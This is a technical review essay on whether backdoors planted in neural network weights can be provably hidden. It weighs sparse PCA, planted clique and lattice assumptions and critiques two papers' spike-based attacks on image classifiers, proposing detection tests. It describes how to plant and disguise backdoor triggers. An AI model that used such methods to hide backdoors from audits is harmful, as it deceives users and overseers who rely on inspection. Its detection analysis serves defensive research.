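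### Lattice problems behind the periodic weights

Planted clique is an assumption about random graphs. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-complete, so a fast method for every graph would also solve thousands of other problems that seem intractable. But this doesn't show that random graphs are hard, because a problem can have some very hard cases and still be easy on typical ones. Berthet and Rigollet give the example of graph bisection, splitting a graph into halves with as few edges as possible between them.

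Bruna and colleagues proved that anyone who could solve random instances of CLWE could also solve certain problems on every lattice. One of these problems is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector to within a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. If this is hard for even some lattices, CLWE is hard on average.

The points of a lattice lie on evenly spaced parallel planes, as the trees in an orchard line up in rows. Blurring each point slightly turns the planes into thin layers like those in the Gaussian pancakes.

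The proof requires noise that isn't extremely small and a pattern that repeats rapidly, with $\gamma$ at least $2\sqrt d$. Slower patterns are easier to detect. The layers change the covariance matrix by about $e^{-O(\gamma^2)}$, and Bruna and colleagues note that a test can detect this change with about $2^{O(\gamma^2)}$ samples and steps. At $\gamma=2\sqrt d$, this test would need a network layer with exponentially many neurons.

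*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* avoids the quantum computer that Bruna and colleagues needed by starting from ordinary learning with errors (LWE), which underlies much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An LWE solver receives random vectors $a$ of whole numbers, each with a number $b$. It has to decide whether the $b$ are random or follow the rule

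$$b=a\cdot s+e \pmod q,$$

where $s$ is a secret vector, $e$ is a small error and "mod $q$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$. CLWE has the same structure but uses Gaussian vectors. Since a solver for CLWE could also solve LWE, the evidence that LWE is hard also supports the Fourier backdoor. That evidence includes earlier reductions from lattice problems to LWE that do not need a quantum computer.

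Because of these reductions, a fast test for the Fourier backdoor would be a major discovery in cryptography, whereas a fast test for the spike might require only a new idea in statistics. The reductions don't prove that the lattice problems themselves are hard.

### Why sparse PCA falls short of cryptographic strength

Cryptographers generally want the computation required by the best attack to grow very quickly with the size of the problem, and any fast attack to have negligible advantage. Sparse PCA has difficulty meeting either requirement.

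The algorithms in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* examine sets of $t$ coordinates, where $t$ lies between 1 and $k$. If all $t$ belong to the spike, a direction spread equally over them picks up a fraction $t/k$ of the extra variance, or $\theta t/k$. The largest random error among all the sets is around $\sqrt{t\log d/n}$. The spike therefore stands out when

$$\theta>k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{tn}}.$$

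There are roughly $d^t$ sets to examine, so the cost of detecting a spike of strength $\theta$ is about $d^{O(t)}$, with $t=k^2\log d/(\theta^2n)$.

In the earlier example, a spike of strength 0.30 needs $t=4$. There are about $4\times10^{14}$ sets of four coordinates out of 10,000, so a machine that checked a billion per second would finish in about five days. A spike of strength 0.20 needs $t=9$, which would take the same machine about 90 trillion years. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show how much the attacker's protection depends on keeping the spike weak.

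Even for the weakest detectable spikes, $t$ never has to exceed $k$. If $k$ is at most $\sqrt d$, the running time is at most about $d^{O(\sqrt d)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than $2^d$. Low-degree calculations in the same paper suggest that no algorithm can do much better. These algorithms rule out security that grows exponentially with $d$, but a large enough layer with a weak enough spike could still be impractical to search.

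The advantage is a more basic obstacle, because the sum of the squared weights alone gives an advantage of about $0.28\,\theta\sqrt{n/d}$. To make this negligible, the attacker would have to weaken the spike until even exhaustive search failed. The backdoor would then be statistically undetectable, but the trigger would have to be enormous.

A reduction from planted clique also can't rule out a quasi-polynomial test for the backdoor, because a quasi-polynomial search solves planted clique. Brennan and Bresler partly avoid this limit by starting from a related problem, planted dense subgraph, in which the hidden group has only slightly more edges than the rest of the graph. No quasi-polynomial algorithm is known for this problem when that difference shrinks as a power of $N$. But their proof covers only spikes that are weaker by a small power of $n$.

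The table compares the assumptions, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Main support | Best known attack | Guarantee for the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted clique is hard for $K$ well below $\sqrt N$ | Decades of failed attempts; lower bounds for restricted algorithms | Search in time $N^{O(\log N)}$ | Supports the ReLU backdoor through sparse PCA, but cannot rule out quasi-polynomial tests |
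| Sparse PCA detection is hard for $\theta$ well below $k/\sqrt n$ | Reductions from planted clique; lower bounds for restricted algorithms | Search in time $d^{O(t)}$, with $t=k^2\log d/(\theta^2n)$ | Every fast test's advantage tends to zero, but is not negligible |
| CLWE is hard for $\gamma\ge2\sqrt d$ | Reductions from worst-case lattice problems and from LWE | Covariance test with about $2^{O(\gamma^2)}$ samples and steps | Every fast test's advantage is negligible |

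## A clean distribution made by adding noise to a trained network

Because the distribution of trained weights is unknown, Choudhary and colleagues construct a clean distribution by adding Gaussian noise to some of the weights of one trained image classifier. They construct the tampered distribution by adding the same noise plus a sparse spike.

They change only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn the features that earlier layers compute from the image into a score for each class. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has just one fully connected layer. For a ten-class task, that layer has 512 inputs and ten columns of weights, one per class.

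### Noise with and without a spike

Write $w_j$ for the original column of weights that leads to output $j$. The two distributions are

$$\text{clean: } w_j+\eta_j,\qquad \text{tampered: } w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s.$$

Here $\eta_j$ is Gaussian noise, which the paper calls dither, with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate. The secret direction $s$ is a unit vector with $k$ non-zero coordinates, and $\xi_j$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ that sets how much of $s$ goes into column $j$. The trigger is a faint change to the image that moves the features along $s$, which raises the score of any class with a large positive $\xi_j$.

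A tester who knows the original weights can subtract them and divide by $\tau$. What remains is one sample per modified column, drawn from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ or from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta ss^\top)$, where $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This is exactly sparse PCA detection. For $n$ modified columns with $d$ inputs, the theorem requires

$$\theta=o\!\left(k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}\right),$$

meaning that $\theta$ becomes vanishingly small relative to the right-hand side as the layer widens. If sparse PCA detection is hard throughout this range, every polynomial-time test has an advantage that tends to zero.

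The reduction takes $n$ samples $y_j$, sets column $j$ to $w_j+\tau y_j$, and runs the test on the resulting network. Samples without a spike give a clean, noisy copy of the original network, and samples with a spike give a tampered one. The argument needs no theory of how training shapes weights, because the original weights are fixed and the same in both cases. For the same reason, it must also hold against a tester who knows those weights.

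### Does a noisy copy count as clean?

Choudhary and colleagues require a sound detector to pass the noisy copies as clean because they treat a backdoor as a property of a network's behaviour. If two networks give the same label to every input, either both have a backdoor or neither does. On this view, the requirement applies even if nobody publishes noisy copies.

To show that the noise is harmless, they prove that it can't change a label if the winning class leads by more than twice the largest change in any class's score. They also compared originals with noisy copies for three networks on three datasets. The original and the copy gave the same label on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points. The attacker's trigger also worked about equally often on both. In a small convolutional network that reads house numbers, the trigger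 produced the target class 28.6% of the time on the original and 29.0% on the noisy copy.

This evidence falls a little short of "the same label on every input". The proof covers only inputs where the top label leads by a comfortable margin, and it assumes that nearly all natural images meet this condition. Triggered images aren't natural, so another trigger could in principle behave differently on the noisy copy, though that seems unlikely with noise this weak. The more serious disagreement is about whether to judge a network by its behaviour at all, since its weights could contain evidence of tampering even if it behaves like any other network.

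*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that such weights don't occur naturally. How much this matters in practice depends on how many honest suppliers add noise. If none did, a test that detected the noise would raise no false alarms. But suppose a repository receives 10,000 models, including ten tampered with in this way and 100 honest noisy copies. The same test would raise ten false alarms for every tampered model it caught. An honest supplier might add noise to protect private training data, for example, but a repository could ask suppliers not to.

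Nobody has shown that a tester without the original weights could recognise the noise. If no fast test can, the theorem also protects the attacker against comparison with ordinary networks, because the advantages add up:

$$\text{tampered vs ordinary}\ \le\ \text{tampered vs noisy}\ +\ \text{noisy vs ordinary}.$$

The last term is unknown, and a rough calculation suggests that it may not be small. Suppose that the 5,120 weights in the last layer of ResNet-18 varied independently from one training run to the next, with a known Gaussian spread. Adding noise with a seventh of that spread would raise the variance by 2%, which is one standard deviation of the measured variance. Real weights are not independent and their spread is unknown, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the term is small.

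Choudhary and colleagues say that any detector's advantage against the noisy copies carries over to the original network, because the copies and the original give nearly the same predictions. This argument works for a detector that sees only predicted labels, but not for one that reads the weights, which is the kind that white-box undetectability concerns.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also points out that the proof assumes ReLU, whereas many recent networks use smoother activation functions. This matters less because the reduction from sparse PCA doesn't depend on that assumption. The assumption helps to show that the trigger's signal survives from one layer to the next, but in ResNet-18 the attack changes only the last layer, so the signal doesn't pass through any later ReLU.

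### Obfuscated networks as the clean reference

Kalavasis and colleagues apply a strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, to their clean models after training. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no fast test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

A standard argument shows how this can hide a backdoor. An attacker first adds a check that no input can pass to an honest program. The program's function stays the same, so after obfuscation nobody can tell that the check is there. The attacker then replaces the impossible check with one that only the holder of a secret can pass. With suitable cryptography the two checks look alike, so the final program is indistinguishable from the honest one.

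Here, equal behaviour is a step in proving that the distributions look alike, whereas Choudhary and colleagues use it as their reason for calling the noisy copies clean. The reference distribution here is also easier to defend, because honest firms have a clearer motive to obfuscate than to add dither. But this form of obfuscation is still impractical, as Choudhary and colleagues note, so a customer who rejected every network obfuscated this way would currently lose nothing.

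### The column for the target class

The reduction requires the coefficients $\xi_j$ to be independent. The attack draws them independently, but then gives the largest to the target class and shuffles the rest among the other classes. If the attacker picks the target at random, this is equivalent to shuffling independent draws, so the columns stay independent.

Most attackers would want a particular target class, such as loan approval. With ten classes, the target's coefficient is then always the largest of ten draws, which averages $1.54\sigma$ instead of zero, so the columns are no longer independent. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a tester who doesn't know $s$ can't exploit the order. That is plausible, but the reduction can't reproduce the order, because it can't identify which of its samples has the largest component along the hidden direction.

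A small change to the reduction recovers most of the guarantee. The modified reduction builds ten networks from the same samples, with a different sample in the target's column each time, and reports a spike if the test flags any of them. If the samples have a spike, one of the ten networks follows the attacker's distribution exactly. If they don't, all ten are clean, and the false positive rate is at most ten times the rate for one network. A test that caught 90% of tampered models with 1% false positives would therefore solve sparse PCA detection with an advantage of at least 0.8, so reliable detection is still hard for a fixed target. The repair doesn't rule out tests with a small advantage, which the theorem as stated also excludes.

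The experiments also reorder the coefficients, a step that is harder to repair. Among the other classes, those whose original weights point most strongly along $s$ receive the most negative coefficients. According to the paper, this leaves the joint distribution unchanged because the coefficients were independent draws. That would be true if the order were chosen independently of the draws, but it depends on both the draws and $s$.

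It also leaves a trace that a tester with the original weights can compute without knowing $s$. The tester multiplies each weight's change by its original value and sums the products. The total averages zero for noisy clean copies, but the refinement shifts that average below zero for tampered networks because it pairs negative coefficients with columns that point along $s$. If $s$ is random, this shift becomes small relative to the noise as the layer widens, so the theorem may well still hold, but the published proof doesn't establish that.

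### From one layer to several

When a network has several fully connected layers, each needs its own secret direction. The directions are linked because the attack builds the second from the neurons that received the largest positive coefficients in the first. The proof switches the layers one at a time from noise alone to noise with a spike, and applies the single-layer reduction at each switch. Each switch adds only a vanishing advantage, and the number of switches is fixed, so the total advantage also vanishes.

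This argument fails because of the link between layers. The reduction inserts samples whose hidden direction is unrelated to the previous layer, so it doesn't produce the attacker's distribution. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a tester could use the link only by recovering the earlier direction, which is at least as hard as detecting the spike.

A pattern can be easy to check even if it is hard to find. Nobody knows how to quickly factor the product of two large primes, but anyone given one of the primes can confirm that it divides the product. Similarly, a second layer might help a tester confirm a pattern that it couldn't have extracted from the first layer alone. The difficulty of recovering a direction therefore isn't enough to show that the test is intractable.

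In this construction, the attack modifies only some of the first layer's columns, and the second direction uses only neurons from that set. A tester with the original weights can see which columns changed, in both clean and tampered networks, and so has a short list of coordinates that must contain the second spike.

For a second layer with 10,000 inputs and 40 modified columns, a spike on 20 coordinates, and a first layer with 40 changed columns, the theorem's bound on $\theta$ is about 10. At $\theta=2$, summing the squared changes over all coordinates gives an advantage of only 0.04, while summing over the 40 listed coordinates gives about 0.5. In larger networks, this shorter sum reliably detects spikes that, according to the theorem, no fast test can detect. The multi-layer statement is therefore false as written for a tester who has the original weights. The single-layer statement doesn't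 have this problem. Of the three networks in the experiments, only the small convolutional one has two fully connected layers.

### Spike strengths in the experiments

Choudhary and colleagues report the ratio $\theta/k$ for each network rather than $\theta$ itself. The table shows what those ratios imply. The bound and the last two columns don't appear in the paper but are calculated from its settings, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. The Vision Transformer (ViT) is an image network built like a language model.

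| Network | $d$ | $k$ | Modified columns | Bound on $\theta$ | Reported $\theta/k$ | Implied $\theta$ | Implied $\sigma/\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (first layer) | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 15 | 128–512 | 4,100–16,400 | 64–128 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 17 | 419–1,164 | 9,200–25,600 | 96–160 |
| ViT | 384 | 19 | 10 | 15 | 337–660 | 6,400–12,500 | 80–112 |

The theorem requires spikes well below the bound, but the spikes used are hundreds of times stronger than it. A misprint seems unlikely, because the implied values of $\sigma/\tau$ are all whole numbers, which suggests they were chosen by hand. In ResNet-18, the noise in a column has a length of about $23\tau$, while the spike typically adds a vector of length $96\tau$ to $160\tau$, which is four to seven times as long as the noise meant to hide it.

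A tester with the original weights could detect the tampering without searching for any direction. The tester would subtract the original weights, divide the differences by $\tau$, and sum the 5,120 squares. For a noisy clean copy, this sum averages 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 101. For a tampered network with $\theta=9{,}200$, it averages about 97,000. A threshold of 6,000 would misclassify fewer than one in 100 million networks of either kind.

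The tester wouldn't need to know $\tau$, because one direction would have far more variance than any other. That direction would be within about five degrees of $s$, so in this case the tester would recover the attacker's secret as well as detect the spike.

These tests need the original weights. A customer would have them if the attacker had modified a public model, but not if the attacker had trained the network privately. Without them, the tester has to separate the spike from whatever structure training left in the weights, and the theorem gives no indication of how hard that is.

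Weaker spikes would satisfy the theorem but make the attack less useful. To lower $\theta$ in ResNet-18 from 9,200 to 17, the attacker could make the spike 23 times smaller, but the trigger's push towards the target class would then be 23 times weaker. The attacker could instead make the noise 23 times larger. The noise now changes some class score by at least 0.22 for one image in a hundred, and that figure would rise to about 5. Half the winning class's average lead is 3 to 4, so the noisy copies would start to mislabel images, and the argument for calling them clean would fail.

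Even at $\theta=17$, a test using the sum of squares would still have an advantage of about 0.56. Reducing the advantage to 0.05 would require a $\theta$ of about 1.3, which is about 7,000 times smaller than the weakest spike reported for ResNet-18.

### What an asymptotic bound permits

Choudhary and colleagues defend their settings by noting that $\theta/k$ doesn't increase systematically with $d$ across the three networks, which makes it compatible with the asymptotic requirement. This is right in a narrow sense, because if the number of classes stays at ten and $\theta$ stays at $419k$, the factor $\sqrt{\log d}$ eventually makes the bound much larger than $\theta$. But the bound would reach $\theta$ only when the layer's width had about 760,000 digits.

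The sum of squares would still distinguish clean from tampered layers at that width. The experiments set $k$ at or near $\sqrt d$ for ResNet-18 and ViT. If $k=\sqrt d$ and $\theta=419k$, the totals for clean and tampered layers differ by about 900 standard deviations at any width. This is the problem already noted with the sparse PCA assumption at $k=\sqrt d$. Setting $k$ to a smaller power of $d$ would avoid it, but no choice of $k$ gives the theorem a numerical guarantee for a layer with 512 inputs. According to the paper, writing the advantage as an explicit function of $d$ would require an explicit rate for planted clique, which nobody has.

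### Accuracy as a test

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the original ResNet-18 and the noisy clean copy were both right 86.8% of the time, while the tampered network was right 78.3% of the time. Anyone with labelled images can measure this difference without looking at the weights.

Choudhary and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.6 percentage points for the clean networks and 4.3 for the tampered ones. If the results follow bell curves, a tester who flags every network below 85% would catch about 94% of the tampered networks and flag almost no clean ones, which gives an advantage of about 0.94.

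Measuring accuracy is a fast test, and the threat model gives the tester access to the data distribution, so this gap shows that the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for these settings. However, the tester has to know how accurate an honest network of this kind should be. A customer who doesn't know might accept 78.3% as the best available.

The accuracy gap for ResNet-18 was 9.1 points on house numbers and 7.0 on traffic signs. For ViT it was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 1.4 on the other datasets, so accuracy would be a much weaker test for ViT. The trigger produced the target class 93.5% of the time for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% for ViT. For ResNet-18 on traffic signs, the rate was only 60.8%, and results differed greatly between seeds.

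### Three existing detectors

The paper also ran three published detectors on ten tampered networks and ten noisy clean copies in each of the nine configurations. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an image that produces each class, and flags a network if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. The mean advantage over all three was 0.12. Adding up the reported rates gives these totals:

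| Detector | Tampered networks flagged, of 90 | Clean copies flagged, of 90 | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing. Its mean advantage is above zero only because the paper's measure averages the absolute difference from each configuration. With ten networks on each side, a detector that flagged each network at random with probability one third would score about 0.17. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every network in a configuration or none.

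UNICORN did somewhat better. It flagged nearly twice as many tampered networks as clean ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty if the runs were independent. But its results were uneven. On house numbers, it flagged nine of ten tampered ResNet-18 networks and four of ten clean copies, but no convolutional networks, tampered or clean.

In these experiments, the backdoor evaded three detectors that search for triggers. None compares the weights with the originals or looks for extra variance along one direction, so their failure is weak evidence about whether sparse PCA is hard. Choudhary and colleagues say that the experiments illustrate the theoretical bound rather than establish it. They did not try the sum of squares, which would have separated the two groups almost perfectly at the reported spike strengths.

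## An unknown clean distribution: the conjecture for trained networks

Choudhary and colleagues added noise to obtain a clean distribution that they could write down. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Marte Eggen, Eirik Reiestad, Kristian Gjøsteen and Inga Strümke, instead uses clean weights exactly as training produces them. These are closer to what a customer would receive, but nobody knows their distribution, so the paper offers a conjecture rather than a proof like that of Goldwasser and colleagues.

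### The two hypotheses

Eggen and colleagues add a fully connected layer just before a classifier's output layer, train the network in the ordinary way, and then tamper with the added layer. The layer has $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs. Each input has a column of $m$ weights, and these $d$ columns serve as the samples. The hypotheses about the layer's weights $W$ are

$$H_0:\ W\sim\mu(0,S),\qquad H_1:\ W\sim\mu(0,\,S'+\theta\,vv^{\top}).$$

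Here $\mu$ is the unknown distribution that training produces, with mean 0 and covariance $S$. The formula is less specific than its Gaussian counterpart because mean and covariance alone don't determine $\mu$. It uses $S'$ instead of $S$ because tampering can also change the rest of the covariance. The attack transforms the trained weights in a way that would add exactly $\theta vv^\top$ to their covariance if they were independent with equal variance. Trained weights don't meet this condition, but the paper assumes they come close enough for the transformation to work.

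The attacker also computes the direction $v$ from the network's outputs instead of drawing it at random. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, fits a linear boundary between the layer's outputs for the two, and keeps only the largest coordinates of the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The spike therefore strengthens a direction that the network has already learned to use.

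### What the conjecture claims

The tester in the conjecture receives one layer of weights and knows both $\theta$ and $v$. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for some settings of the attack, no practical test can reject the null hypothesis with a useful probability of success.

This is much looser than the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use. It has no numerical definitions of "practical" and "useful", and no stated range of settings. The conjecture is also only interesting in settings where the trigger succeeds much more often on the tampered model than on a clean one. If $\theta$ is close enough to zero and the transformation changes nothing else, the tampered layer is almost the same as the clean one, so no test works, but the backdoor doesn't work either.

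### With the direction known, one number is enough

In sparse PCA detection, the tester fails because it can't find the direction. Here the tester already has it, and can project each column $w_j$ onto $v$ and average the squares:

$$T=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}(w_j\cdot v)^2.$$

This is the variance test from the earlier examples with a known direction. If the clean weights were independent Gaussian draws with a known variance, the test would have an advantage of about 0.55 on a layer with 512 inputs, even if the spike raised the variance along $v$ by only 10%.

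A real tester would have to estimate $v$ from examples of the two classes. Eggen and colleagues note that these estimates vary between training runs and depend on the examples used, though two estimates for the same pair of classes are related. The variance test still works well with a rough estimate, since one that is 45 degrees from $v$ picks up half of the extra variance. A tester who doesn't know which classes the attacker chose can feasibly test every pair, because ten classes form only 45 pairs.

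What the tester lacks, then, is the value that $T$ would have had without tampering.

The paper expects detection to fail, first because modern networks have so many weights that a single spike is hard to find. This is a good reason when $v$ is unknown, but once $v$ is known, the number of other directions no longer matters, and additional columns make $T$ more precise.

### Learned structure that resembles a spike

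The paper's second reason, that learned correlations may look like a planted spike, is stronger. Since $v$ separates two classes, we would expect even a clean network to learn something along $v$.

Studies of trained weights support the general point. They usually compare a layer's eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur interval for pure noise, and treat eigenvalues above it, called outliers, as structure. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a theory in which a newly initialised layer has no outliers, and they emerge from the noise as training updates accumulate, much as a spike does in the BBP transition.

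*Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) analysed layers from image networks such as AlexNet and Inception. Smaller and older networks had an eigenvalue size that separated signal from noise, but in the more modern ones the eigenvalues had heavy tails, with no such dividing line. Martin and Mahoney's longer account, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes six patterns that trained layers can show, only one of which is noise plus a few spikes.

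Outliers can have several causes other than a backdoor. According to *SETOL* (2025), they carry much of the information that lets a network generalise to new data. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) links some of them to overfitting. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) examined related matrices rather than the weights themselves, and found that removing the part due to differences between classes eliminated the largest outliers.

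Eggen and colleagues therefore argue that an eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur limit could as easily reflect a learned feature as a planted spike. This objection seems right for a test that flags every outlier. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the same limit to find learned structure in language-model layers, and warns that the limit is only approximate for trained weights.

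The objection is weaker against a test that uses the size of the variance along $v$. If clean layers have outliers at five times the noise level, that doesn't explain an outlier at 150 times. The spectral studies establish that clean layers have outliers, but they don't measure the variance along a direction separating two classes, or how much it differs between training runs. Some of the paper's support is also indirect. It cites work in which the number of outliers in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, matches the number of classes, but the hypothesis test uses the covariance, which is a different matrix.

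### Three meanings of "intractable"

The paper calls detection "computationally intractable", but a test can be out of reach for quite different reasons.

The answer may be *unidentifiable*, meaning that what the tester knows is compatible with both hypotheses. Suppose $T$ is 20 times the layer's average variance. If honest training gives multiples between 1 and 3, the layer is almost certainly tampered with. If it gives multiples between 1 and 50, the layer may well be clean. A tester who doesn't know which range is correct can't determine whether the layer is clean by computing for longer. Pichler and colleagues proved an impossibility of this kind when the tester knows nothing about the attacker, whereas here the tester doesn't know what honest training produces.

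A problem is *computationally hard* when the tester knows both distributions and they differ, but no fast algorithm can tell them apart. Researchers believe this is true for weak sparse spikes and for the periodic weights in the Fourier network.

Or there may simply be *no known test*. Researchers have tried several methods and all of them failed, but someone could still find a good test soon.

When $v$ is known, most of the difficulty in the conjecture seems to come from unidentifiability. The one real computational obstacle is that the best possible test would compare the probability of the delivered weights under honest training with their probability under tampering, and nobody can calculate either. But a tester who uses $T$ doesn't need those probabilities, and can estimate the range of $T$ for clean models by training a few dozen and recording $T$ for each.

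Eggen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that their tester, a customer of a machine-learning service, can't train clean models, which is true of many real customers. The assumption makes the conjecture more plausible by restricting the tester's information, but it wouldn't apply to an auditor who could train clean models. Even this auditor would fail if clean models varied so much in every measurable respect that they overlapped with tampered ones, but the paper doesn't measure that variation.

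### How large is a spike of 0.1?

The main experiments use $\theta=0.1$, which may not be small relative to the variance in other directions. In the paper's formula for the spiked covariance, $\sigma^2I+\theta vv^\top$, $\theta$ is an absolute amount of variance, so its relative strength is $\theta/\sigma^2$. The paper reports neither $\sigma^2$ nor how the added layer was initialised.

A likely value comes from the default initialization of *Linear*, the standard fully connected layer in the widely used PyTorch library. Each weight starts as a uniform draw between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, which has variance $1/(3d)$. That is about 0.00065 in the ResNet-18 experiments, where the layer has 512 inputs, and 0.00043 in the ViT experiments, where it has 768. If training left the overall variance near these values, the spike was about 154 times the background variance in ResNet-18 and 230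 times in ViT.

Eggen and colleagues also varied $\theta$ for a ResNet-18 trained on blood cell images. The second column below assumes PyTorch's default variance.

| $\theta$ | Implied $\theta/\sigma^2$ | Trigger success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.025 | 38 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 154 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 384 | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 1,536 | 100% | 80.7% |

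These results would be hard to explain if $\sigma^2$ were close to 1, because raising the variance along one direction from 1.01 to 1.025 could hardly increase the trigger's success rate from 24% to 88%. The paper's histograms also suggest that $\sigma^2$ is not close to 1, since the tampered layer's weights have visibly heavier tails. If the spike covers a tenth of the 512 coordinates, a relative strength of 154 quadruples the variance of the affected weights, whereas a relative strength of 0.1 would raise it by only about 0.2%.

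The paper recommends making $m$ and $d$ about equal, so that the noise eigenvalues spread widely enough to hide a spike. With equal dimensions, the BBP threshold given in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) is $\theta=\sigma^2$. In a random layer with PyTorch's default variance, the spike at $\theta=0.1$ would produce an eigenvalue of about $156\sigma^2$. Even at $\theta=0.01$, where the trigger mostly failed, the eigenvalue would be about $17\sigma^2$, which is still too large for noise alone to hide.

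The sparse PCA proof would not cover them even if the weights were Gaussian and $v$ were random. A relative strength of 154 is far above the level at which a spike can be detected from the largest eigenvalue, and 51 non-zero coordinates are more than $\sqrt{512}\approx23$, roughly the most for which sparsity makes detection hard.

For training to raise $\sigma^2$ to 0.1, a typical weight would have to grow to about 0.32, some 12 times its default size. The network was trained for five passes over the data with Adam, an optimiser that usually moves each weight by at most the learning rate, here 0.0001, per step. Reaching 0.32 would take about 3,000 steps in the same direction, which seems unlikely for the layer as a whole.

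Along a single direction, though, small movements add up faster. If $v$ had 51 equal coordinates and all the weights feeding them moved in one consistent pattern, about 440 steps would create as much variance along $v$ as the spike does. Real training is not that consistent, but it could still produce structure of a comparable size. The conjecture for these settings depends on how much of this structure clean layers contain.

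### Which matrix does the tester see?

The conjecture is about the added layer, which the customer never receives. After tampering, the attacker multiplies this layer into the output layer so that the network has its standard architecture again. For a ten-class ResNet-18, the tester sees a $10\times512$ matrix instead of a $512\times512$ one.

Write $U$ for the original output weights. Each column $w_j$ of the added layer becomes $Uw_j$, so under the alternative hypothesis the columns of the merged layer have covariance

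$$US'U^{\top}+\theta\,(Uv)(Uv)^{\top}.$$

The spike is still there, but it now lies along $Uv$, in a space with one dimension per class.

If no practical test worked on $U$ and the added layer, none would work on the merged layer, because a tester who had both matrices could multiply them. But some of the reasons for the conjecture don't apply to the merged layer. It has 5,120 weights instead of 262,144, and it gives the tester 512 samples in only ten dimensions, so the advice about equal dimensions doesn't apply to the matrix the tester sees. With these dimensions, pure noise would give eigenvalues between about 0.74 and 1.30 times the true variance. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* notes that every spike eventually rises above the noise as the number of dimensions becomes negligible relative to the number of samples.

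However, merging dilutes the spike. If the entries of $U$ were independent random numbers, its relative strength would fall by a factor of about $512/10$, from 154 to 3, which is still about 20 times the threshold for ten dimensions. The dilution is probably smaller in practice, because $v$ points from one class to another and training makes $U$ respond to such directions.

The attacker's best protection here is again learned structure, which should be strong in a layer whose only job is to score the classes. A tester could look for the spike by comparing the lengths of the ten rows, each of which holds the weights for one class. If the added layer's weights were otherwise independent with equal variance, tampering would multiply the expected squared length of a class's row by

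$$1+\frac{\theta}{\sigma^2}\cos^2\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between $v$ and that class's row in $U$. With a relative strength of 154 and a cosine of 0.2, the row would become about 2.7 times as long. This comparison needs only the delivered model. Honest training also gives rows of different lengths, so it might not work, but it is cheap and the paper doesn't report trying it.

The paper's null hypothesis also does not match the clean models relevant to most customers. An honest supplier of a standard ResNet-18 trains its output layer directly, whereas the attacker's output layer is a product of two trained matrices. With PyTorch's default settings, the entries of such a product start with a third of the variance of those in an ordinary output layer. Training may remove this difference or enlarge it, but either way $\mu(0,S)$ does not describe the distribution of ordinary output layers.

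### Experiments on image classifiers

Eggen and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 and ViT with CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). They used two pairs of classes for each network and dataset, for a total of 16 configurations, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. The trigger produced the target class in 85–100% of cases on tampered models and in 0–96% on clean ones. The table gives the averages for ResNet-18.

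| Source and target class | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, tampered | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil to eosinophil (blood) | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Erythroblast to basophil (blood) | 49% | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| Deer to horse (CIFAR-10) | 64% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| Ship to truck (CIFAR-10) | 33% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Melanocytic nevi to vascular lesions (skin) | 89% | 95% | 77% | 71% |
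| Melanoma to dermatofibroma (skin) | 57% | 98% | 77% | 73% |
| Background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 93% | 87% |

The backdoor clearly has an effect, but its size ranges from 6 to 77 percentage points. The comparison also favours the tampered model, because the attacker designed each trigger for that model and then reused it on the clean one. A trigger designed for the clean model would probably have worked better on that model.

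The paper calls the loss of accuracy minimal, which is fair for blood cells, but the loss reaches 9 points for one of the tissue pairs. A customer who knew that this kind of network usually gets 94% on CIFAR-10 would have reason to question one that got 89%. The table gives a margin of error for the tampered models' accuracy but not for the clean models', so it doesn't show how unusual such a result would be from an honest supplier.

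### What surviving the defences shows

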